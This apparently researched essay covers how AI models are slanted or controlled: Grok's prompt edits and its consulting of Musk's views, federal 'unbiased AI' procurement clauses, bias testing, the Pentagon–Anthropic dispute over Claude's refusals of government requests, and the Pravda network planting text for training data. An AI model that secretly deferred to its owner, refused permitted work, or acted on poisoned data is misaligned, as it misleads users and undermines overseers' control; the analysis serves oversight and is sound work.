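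At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, engineers updated a different part of the bot's code. xAI said the update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI tested individual lines of the instructions to find the cause. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), the company blamed three lines, which said that Grok was not afraid to offend the politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. Under these instructions, Grok went along with hateful threads instead of refusing.

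Musk released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users quickly noticed that it sometimes looked up his opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced this on his first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model's reasoning log showed that it searched for Musk's posts about the conflict, then answered "Israel". When another user asked, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, Grok also looked up Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango.

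Willison read Grok's system prompt and found no mention of Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt instructed Grok to find sources representing all parties. Willison's best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. When he reworded the question to ask whom "one" should support, Grok instead wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

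On 15 July xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and had then searched for what Musk or the company had said in order to align itself with them. xAI added a line to Grok's instructions saying that its answers must not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

This habit would have been a secret loyalty if xAI had trained it into Grok on purpose and hidden it. Even an accidental habit of this kind is a serious fault in a referee, because it can favour the owner without anyone asking it to. The repair only added another instruction, so the tendency presumably remains in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and could return if that instruction were deleted.

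### How far the answers moved

The *New York Times* tried to measure how much the prompts affected Grok's answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok's answer with the prompt of 16 May named neither side. In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over an answer to a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and promised a fix. Grok's answer with the prompt of 6 July associated the left with more violent incidents.

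Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the *Times* passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI evidently had only rough control over Grok's answers through its prompts.

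A business version that ran without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public version came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison between the two versions supports this well. The comparison over time is weaker evidence, because xAI replaced the model on 9 July, and rerunning an old prompt isolates the prompt's effect only if the model stays the same.

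Later reports differ on which party Grok favors. In November 2025 the conservative site PJ Media complained in *Grok recommends voting Democrat when given sample ballots* (2025) that Grok had recommended only Democrats on a sample ballot for Virginia. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, released Grok 4.7 in September 2026 (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). A month later a research team called Convovo asked that version whom to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each. When it picked a major-party candidate, it picked the Republican 92% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time.

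These figures, reported by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) in *AI也有政黨傾向*, probably exaggerate how strongly the models lean, because Convovo told them to name one candidate and not to hedge, and a model with a slight preference can give the same answer every time. Grok still refused in 375 of its 1,437 answers. When Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections. Search results may therefore strongly affect Grok's answers, although Convovo changed two things at once. The sample ballots and the Convovo test also used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, so they do not show that anyone deliberately moved it from one party to the other.

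### Why the system prompt is the cheapest place to tilt a model

A builder who fine-tunes a model to change its behaviour has to collect examples, pay for computing time, test the result and put a new model into service. Changing the system prompt only requires editing a text file. The new text applies to every user's next question, and one person with access to the file can change it at any hour.

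The builder can also undo the change just as fast. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to score contract bids between 2:00 and 3:00 one afternoon. An employee could add a sentence favouring one firm to the system's prompt at 1:55 and delete it at 3:05. Anyone who inspected the prompt the next day would find nothing wrong, unless the system kept every version in a record the employee could not alter. Fine-tuning is harder to use this way because it produces a changed model that somebody has to swap in and out.

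Prompts give imprecise control over a model's answers, as Grok's left-leaning answers on abortion and its "MechaHitler" posts show. A builder who wants a precise and lasting bias may do better with fine-tuning. But because a prompt is written in ordinary language, it is the easiest part of the system to corrupt or inspect. A losing bidder's lawyer could object to a specific sentence, provided the lawyer sees the text that was actually in use.

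### xAI's three remedies

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor its answers around the clock. The events of July tested all three promises within two months.

Publishing Grok's prompts has done some good. xAI keeps the prompts for its chat assistant and the X bot in a public folder on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where outsiders can compare versions line by line and see when the wording changed. Journalists reported the new instructions about media bias before the antisemitic posts appeared.

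But a published prompt does not prove that Grok is running the same text. xAI blamed the July posts partly on the line about not being afraid to offend. Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Employees were copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged the company to make the folder update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Employees could then no longer forget to update it, but users would still depend on xAI to connect the folder to the right file.

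Users can ask Grok to recite its instructions, as Willison did, but a model may recite them wrongly or follow an instruction to omit a line. The more expensive Grok 4 Heavy refused when a user asked. Willison first thought the refusal was deliberate, then added that it might be a display fault and could not tell which it was.

Convovo ran into a similar problem in 2026. Its researchers added no system prompt, yet each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 900 English words. 林 writes that they could not see or remove this text. It may only be a technical description of the search tool, but it is easily long enough to contain political instructions.

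Even the true system prompt would not reveal the weights or the fine-tuning data. The softened answers of April 2025 may have come from either, and Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's views probably did too. When someone called on xAI to be open about its other controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

The second remedy, review, already existed in some form. xAI admitted that whoever changed the prompt in May had circumvented its review process, so the company was promising to enforce a rule that an employee had broken. The July failure happened because an update elsewhere in the code brought the old instructions back. Reviewers who looked only at edits to the prompt would have missed it. To catch it, they would have needed to check the complete text that reached the model after every software update.

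Review also restrains employees much better than it restrains an owner. If Musk asks for less deference to the media and two engineers approve the new wording, the process has worked as designed. Independent reviewers would help only if they could reject such changes.

xAI's monitoring failed its first serious test. xAI says it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, and by its own timings it took roughly three hours or more to disable the bot. Users, rather than the monitoring team, publicly exposed Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, which were easy to spot because his name appeared in the log. A team that looks for scandalous posts is unlikely to notice that answers about taxes have moved slightly to the right, and it has no reason to report the shift if managers ordered it.

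### An employee, an owner or an accident

When Grok's answers match Musk's opinions, an employee may have acted alone, Musk may have wanted the change, or training may have produced it without anyone planning it. A user on X would see the same answer in each case. Records and experiments could separate them:

| Explanation | What one would expect | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue employee | A single edit that no manager knew about | Edit history with names and approvals, access logs, the employee's messages |
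| Owner's wish | Several changes in the owner's direction, often after he complains | His messages to staff, managers' approvals, the dates of his complaints |
| Unplanned effect of training | Behaviour that no instruction asks for and that depends on how the question is worded | The prompt actually in use, tests without it, fine-tuning data that does not reward the behaviour |

The wishes of Grok's owner, Elon Musk, best explain the prompt changes of June and July 2025. Musk publicly complained about particular answers and promised to fix them, and answers then changed in the direction he wanted. This evidence is unusually good because he announced his intentions on X, whereas a phone call to an engineer would have left much less evidence.

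xAI's claim that an employee acted alone is plausible for both the February and May edits, but the public evidence hardly distinguishes this from an employee following orders. Both edits suited Musk's views or interests. The company reversed them quickly, but it would probably have done so after a public embarrassment whoever was responsible. The two explanations can also overlap, because an employee might make an edit without being told to, guessing that the owner would like it. Babuschkin said that the employee in February thought the change would help. If the employee was guessing in this way, the access logs would show a rogue employee even though the owner's known preferences had caused the edit.

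Grok 4's searches for Musk's views look unintended. The prompt contained no instruction to make them, the model's log included a reason for them, and a small change of wording could stop them. Willison thought there was a good chance of this, but he could not see the fine-tuning data, which might have rewarded agreement with Musk.

To narrow this down, researchers could tell the same model in its prompt that a different company built it, then see whose opinions it looks up. If it looked up those of the other company's chief executive, it would probably have a general habit of deferring to whoever owns it. If it still looked up Musk's, training that favoured him specifically would be a more likely cause.

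Establishing who made the edit in May requires the edit history and access logs, which xAI holds, because experiments on the model cannot identify the person. xAI could have let an outside investigator read these records without publishing the employee's name, but in its statement it offered only its own "thorough investigation".

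## The US government as a buyer of unbiased AI

Unlike users of Grok, who cannot make xAI hand over its edit history, the US government is a large enough customer to make disclosure a condition of sale. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to this effect, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

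The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires a model to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

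That exception turns part of the order into a disclosure rule. Suppliers can be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results, so a developer that openly gave its model a slant might satisfy this part of the order. The ban also covers only judgements built in "intentionally". Grok 4 had a habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions, but it had no known instruction to do so, so this might not have broken the ban.

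### What suppliers must hand over, and who judges

In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to ask each supplier of a language model for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for complaints about biased answers, and a "card" summarizing the model's training, risks and test scores. An agency may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, descriptions of content filters, and details of any training done outside the United States.

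Vought advises agencies not to demand a model's weights if they can avoid it. His guidance exempts national security systems, though he encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies then had to turn the guidance into contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a standard clause in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), whose contracts many other agencies use, held two rounds of public comment before its clause took effect on 19 October (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A day later, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates that they can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

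| | Budget office guidance | Energy Department clause | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's duty | Comply with both principles | Comply with both principles, reworded | Make "reasonable efforts" to build a factual, objective model |
| What the supplier provides | The four basic items, and more if the agency asks | Similar documents, advance notice of important changes, and test results and system prompts on request | Documents and testing methods on request, and notice within seven days of changes that materially increase bias |
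| Who judges | The agency | The department | The government, which can run its own automated tests |
| Penalty | Termination if the supplier refuses to correct a violation | Withheld payment, suspended functions, a bad performance record or termination | Suspension at any time, or termination |

The four items that every agency must request do not include the system prompt, which is the easiest place to slant a model, although the Energy Department can ask for it. The department's suppliers must also announce important changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies and content moderation. That list doesn't mention system prompts, but a government lawyer could argue that a prompt forms part of a safety policy. Suppliers must recheck their models once a year unless the department sets another schedule, so a supplier could add a slanted prompt and remove it before the next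 check.

Many suppliers also lack control over the models they sell, because agencies often buy through resellers or buy software that contains another company's model. Vought acknowledges that such suppliers may know less than the developer and that their access depends on the developer's cooperation. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, told the GSA that such contractors generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The software company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another firm's model. Both comments appear in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Under the final clause, the main contractor remains responsible but only has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

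The financial penalty also became milder. Under Trump's executive order, a supplier must pay the cost of taking its system out of service if an agency ends the contract over a violation that the supplier has had time to fix. The GSA capped this liability at 25% of the affected purchase order's value, so a supplier with a $10 million order would owe at most $2.5 million. Losing the order, and perhaps later ones, would probably cost the supplier more.

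### Whether the rule removes political influence

The rule discourages developers from hiding their own politics in models that officials use. This is useful because federal employees may rely on these models to summarise complaints or draft letters, and most of them cannot check whether the developer has biased the answers. The government, like any customer, is also entitled to decide what it buys. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and it applies only to what agencies purchase.

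However, somebody has to decide which answers are ideological, and the contracts give that job to agencies that report to the president. When Trump signed the order, he said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order's definition of DEI includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, which few people would defend in a reference tool. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and debate. A model that explains the evidence for and against unconscious bias would follow the truth-seeking principle, but a hostile official could object that it had incorporated the concept. All three of the order's examples of biased AI concern race or gender, and all are errors of a kind that American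 conservatives complain about. One is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

Later texts are more even-handed. Vought's guidance restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". The Energy Department's clause forbids a model to systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, which would cover a slant towards the president's party as well as one against it. The GSA's drafts had included a ban on embedding partisan judgements, but the agency dropped it, along with most references to the principles.

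The GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people", as Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final version much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but still saw a little room for an official to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

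An official might not need formal penalties to change a model's answers. Suppose someone at an agency phones a supplier to say that its model sounds ideological on climate policy, and mentions that the GSA clause lets the government suspend a model at any time. The supplier could soften the answers that afternoon by editing the prompt. If it sells the same model to the public, other users might get the softened answers too. The only traces would be the phone call and an edit that the supplier has no reason to publicise.

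The rule also leaves agencies free to slant the models they buy. Its contract terms bind suppliers, while Vought's guidance suggests that agencies ask for customisable system instructions, which an agency could make partisan. Other laws may forbid that, but a citizen could not rely on the order in court, because it creates no right enforceable against the government.

The rule therefore somewhat limits developers' influence over a model, but it also gives the government a way to bias one. How far officials have used this power is unclear. If the government published its tests and every complaint it makes to a supplier, outsiders could see whether agencies object to slants in both directions, and this would restrain officials.

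### How companies measure political slant

Developers have tried to measure neutrality numerically, usually by sending a model two requests on the same subject from opposite political sides and comparing the replies. A tester might ask for an essay in favour of requiring photo identification at polling stations, then for one against it. If the model writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair counts as uneven.

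Anthropic has used such "paired prompts" to assess its models since February 2025, five months before Trump's order, so the order cannot have been why it started. It published the method and a comparison with rivals' models in November 2025, while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. The test contained 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and covered essays, humour and analytical questions. AI graders judged whether a model put equal effort into both replies, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused to answer.

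According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Sampling error alone could explain a gap of one point. If the prompt pairs were a random sample, a score of 95% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.2 points. The true margin is probably wider because the test used nine pairs on each topic.

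OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. OpenAI found that GPT-5 generally stayed neutral but showed moderate bias in emotionally charged cases, for instance by giving personal opinions or presenting only one side. The Decoder reports that strongly liberal prompts triggered more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the gap appeared smaller than in earlier models. The main result was a 30% reduction in bias, which Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* treats with some caution because OpenAI ran the evaluation itself.

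Both companies evaluated their own models. Each defined bias, chose the questions and built the grading system. Anthropic also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, as a grader. Two rival models scored better than it did, which is evidence against crude cheating. But a company can also influence a test unintentionally, because it tends to measure the faults it has already trained its model to avoid.

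Anthropic checked its grader by having OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Someone who cares mainly about tone might agree with GPT-5, but a campaign worker who needed an essay would not. Anthropic concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

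A model can also score high and still consistently favour one side. If the score is the share of pairs handled evenly, 95% means about 68 pairs were uneven. Those could be split equally between the two sides, leaving no overall lean, or they could all favour the same party, and the score would be the same.

Paired prompts also can't test questions that have no opposing version, such as what the greatest threat to Western civilisation is. Forced choices, like those in Convovo's election test, can reveal slight preferences that comparing essays would miss.

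Ordinary users may see slant where a developer's test finds little. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw most of the models as leaning left. Asking the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. The study avoids the problem of developers grading themselves, but perception is also an imperfect standard. If most people in a country believed something false about crime rates, a model that gave the right figures would look biased to them.

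Perfect neutrality is probably out of reach whatever the measure, as Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It*. A model's training data, its developers' choices and its users' expectations all carry political assumptions, and even refusing to discuss a subject can help one side. Fisher and colleagues think developers can still come closer to neutrality, for example by presenting several reasonable views or being open about a model's leanings. On this view, a government should ask how far and in which direction a model leans instead of certifying it as unbiased.

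The two federal principles can also conflict. Suppose a tester asks for one essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they do not. A truth-seeking model should help more with the second, because the evidence supports it, but it would score lower on a paired test for doing so. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which questions are settled. Under the Energy Department's clause, the supplier runs the tests but the government approves or defines the questions, so it can influence the result through its choice of pairs.

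Neither company's test would show whether a model favours a particular firm. A model could add two points to every bid from its developer's business partners and still write balanced essays about immigration. The neutrality principle concerns ideology and would not clearly cover such favouritism, although the truth-seeking principle might. An agency that wants to use a model to score bids would need to test for favouritism separately.

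### What suppliers disclose about themselves

The federal rule relies heavily on documents that suppliers write about their own products. State and local governments already have experience with such documents. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about matters such as the system's data, testing and intended use. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, offers the form to governments that buy AI. Two experts reviewed 39 completed forms, and the team interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. The interviewees included a chief executive and a chief technology officer who sell software for evaluating proposals, the kind of product that a ministry might use to rank bids.

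Governments wanted the forms to help them assess risks and compare products. Suppliers often treated them as marketing or as an undemanding obligation, and many answers lacked the detail about design and testing that a buyer would need. Suppliers had reason to say little, because the forms were voluntary and often public, and a frank answer could help a competitor or create legal trouble. The coalition mainly checked whether a form was complete and left each government to judge whether the answers were accurate.

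Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms useful for starting conversations between buyers and suppliers, and they recommend adding hands-on tests or outside evaluation. Their sample is small and comes from organisations that had some interest in the coalition, so it may make suppliers look more cooperative than they usually are.

Federal contracts give suppliers stronger reasons to be accurate, since an agency can withhold payment or end the contract. But the four basic items in Vought's guidance are mostly documents that developers already write for all their customers, and they probably share some of the FactSheets' weaknesses. An agency also has to discover a fault before it can penalize the supplier. A supplier may not know about a bias in somebody else's model, or it can fill in every field and deliberately leave out the sentence it plans to add to the prompt.

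### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Disclosure describes a model at one moment, but a supplier may be able to influence it for years. This continuing influence is central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to relax these terms, and Anthropic refused (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

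In March 2026, after months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), both men accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

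One of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines a supply-chain risk broadly, as the risk that any person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to spy on its users or disrupt how it works. The other, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the military's purchases for sensitive systems and refers to sabotage by an "adversary". An American company that openly argues with its customer about contract terms fits the first definition better than the second, but still not well.

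The two laws led to separate court cases with opposite results. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the section 3252 designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

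The majority rejected Anthropic's claims that the exclusion was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond what the law allows. It also disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the military considered essential, not to punish the company for supporting more regulation of AI. The designation keeps the military and its contractors from using Claude.

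On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### What a supplier can do after delivery

Whether Anthropic endangers military operations depends partly on whether the company can still change a model, make it refuse a task or switch it off after the Pentagon has received it. This varies with where the model runs.

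| Where the model runs | Can the supplier change it? | Can it make the model refuse? | Can it switch the model off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own servers | Yes, at any time | Yes, through training, system prompts or filters | Yes |
| A cloud company's servers | Through updates, which the customer may be able to reject | Through training, and through any prompts or filters it still controls | Perhaps, with the cloud company's help |
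| The customer's isolated network | Only by delivering a new version | Only through training or filters it added before delivery | No, unless it built in an expiry date or hidden trigger |

The government's best evidence is Claude's refusals. The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The parties had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation already under way. A commander relying on a tool has good reason to worry if its supplier might decide partway through an operation that this use isn't allowed.

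The evidence that Anthropic could disable Claude remotely looks weaker. Katsas's "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" is a forecast, and neither Stanciuc nor Reuters mentions Anthropic switching off a military system. WIRED reported that an Anthropic executive denied in a March court filing that the company could manipulate Claude once the military had it running. The denial is plausible for a copy on an isolated network, which the company's engineers cannot reach.

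The denial does not cover everything that worries the Pentagon. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse a task before delivery, Claude would refuse it without any connection to the company. The next version could contain new restrictions, and a military that declined it would be left with an ageing model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic does seem to have that ability, but so does every developer that trains a model and supplies its updates. Anthropic differed in that it had openly stated which uses it would not allow.

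Engineers could settle much of this without a court. The Pentagon could run Claude on an isolated network and regularly compare the model file in use with the one it accepted, which would reveal any change. Before relying on the model, it could test it on thousands of realistic tasks and record each refusal. It could also keep an approved older version in case an update behaved differently. These steps would catch ordinary restrictions, including badly designed ones that block harmless work. They might miss a refusal that someone had deliberately hidden behind a rare trigger, but nobody in the reported rulings accused Anthropic of planting one.

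The case is about control over the model and has little to do with bias. The Pentagon complained that Claude might not do a job, not that it would do the job in a way that favours a party or a company. Even a perfectly neutral model could stop working when its supplier objects, and putting a model beyond its supplier's reach would not remove any slant it acquired in training. Paired prompts, which test for bias, would not have helped either side in court.

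A supplier's continuing control over an AI system, however, could be used to bias decisions that people depend on. The Pentagon feared that a supplier would use this control to withhold a service, but a bribed employee could also use it to steer a contract to whoever paid the bribe.

Taking power away from the supplier can give it to the government. In March 2026, the same month as Hegseth's designation, the GSA circulated a draft clause that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose. The draft would also have forbidden a system to refuse work because of the supplier's discretionary policies, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The final clause overrides any supplier policies and terms of service that conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley's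 *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

Under terms like those in the March draft, a supplier's rules would be less likely to interrupt an agency's work. But the public would lose a possible obstacle to misuse, because a developer that can refuse to take part in mass surveillance limits what officials can do with its model. The agency's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what counts as "any lawful purpose", and they might do so in secret. Citizens would then have to trust the agency alone, whereas before, the agency and the supplier could each have stopped the other.

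## Outsiders who plant text in training data

Outsiders can try to influence a model by publishing text for developers to collect as training data. Unlike a supplier that can alter a model after delivery, they can stay anonymous and need no contract. They don't have to bribe an employee or steal a password, and the developer may never find out.

### How a web page reaches a model

Much of the text developers use for pre-training comes from Common Crawl, a public archive whose software follows links across the web and saves what it finds. Each monthly release holds roughly 2 billion pages, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). A website's owner can post a file to help crawlers find all the site's pages, or one to ask them to stay away, though crawlers can ignore that request.

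Developers then filter the archive, typically discarding spam and badly written pages and removing duplicates, since a model learns more from text that it sees repeatedly. Some duplicates often remain. FineWeb, an open collection of training text built from Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can enter it many times. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, or 58 million without the repeats.

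Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question and write their answer from the pages they find. A planted page can affect those answers as soon as the search engine lists it, but the operator can stop this by blocking the site. Text that a model learned in training stays in its weights, and nobody can simply delete one page from them. When a chatbot repeats a false story, users often can't tell whether the story came from training or from a search.

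### The Pravda network

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media, official statements and posts by pro-Kremlin influencers. It started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early 2025 it targeted 49 countries in dozens of languages, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the sites.

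The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles a year, or roughly 10,000 a day. Pulse Z cites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, for figures of about 6,000 a day in 2024 and as many as 23,000 a day later.

Hardly anyone reads these articles. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network probably publishes for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). This is a reasonable guess, since the network publishes 10,000 articles a day for so few readers. The articles can still reach the public through chatbots, or through Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to Pravda sites.

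NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles. President Zelensky had not banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, which had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban when NewsGuard asked why he had imposed it.

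The headline figure of a third is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. A third of the prompts came from the imaginary propagandist, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot urged caution about the claim.

Later studies found much less Pravda material in chatbots' answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots, several times each, from locations in Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four answers cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim. ISD's *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda.

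The largest of these tests covered Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Pravda accounted for 1% of the citations to sources from hostile states. Most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that publish under their own names.

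### Manipulation, or a lack of better sources

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the chatbots they tested cited Pravda because they found no better source, not because Russian propagandists had groomed them. They attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources barely cover. The citations came from narrow prompts, such as ones about particular laboratories in Armenia, while prompts about broad, widely debunked claims produced none. If the grooming had succeeded, they reason, Pravda should turn up across all kinds of questions.

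The two explanations overlap. Anyone who invents an event also creates a data void, because newspapers don't report on things that never happened. In October 2026 GDI, a group that tracks online disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions built from such gaps (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). It collected 128 answers from each model, and both repeated the contested claim about 70% of the time. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%.

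One question asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Mistral was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes. The high rates come from questions chosen to be difficult, so they do not contradict the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. But a propagandist who wants a chatbot to confirm a particular story only needs it to get that story wrong.

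In the Latvian study, hostile states' sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids don't explain everything either. The language of the question mattered much more. Such sources were cited in 34.6% of answers in Russian, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants choose sources rather than a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely labelled a source as belonging to a state.

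Omitting the source of a claim may matter as much as stating a falsehood. Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda body under EU sanctions. About one in six supported the claims, and another 31% used them without saying where they came from, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

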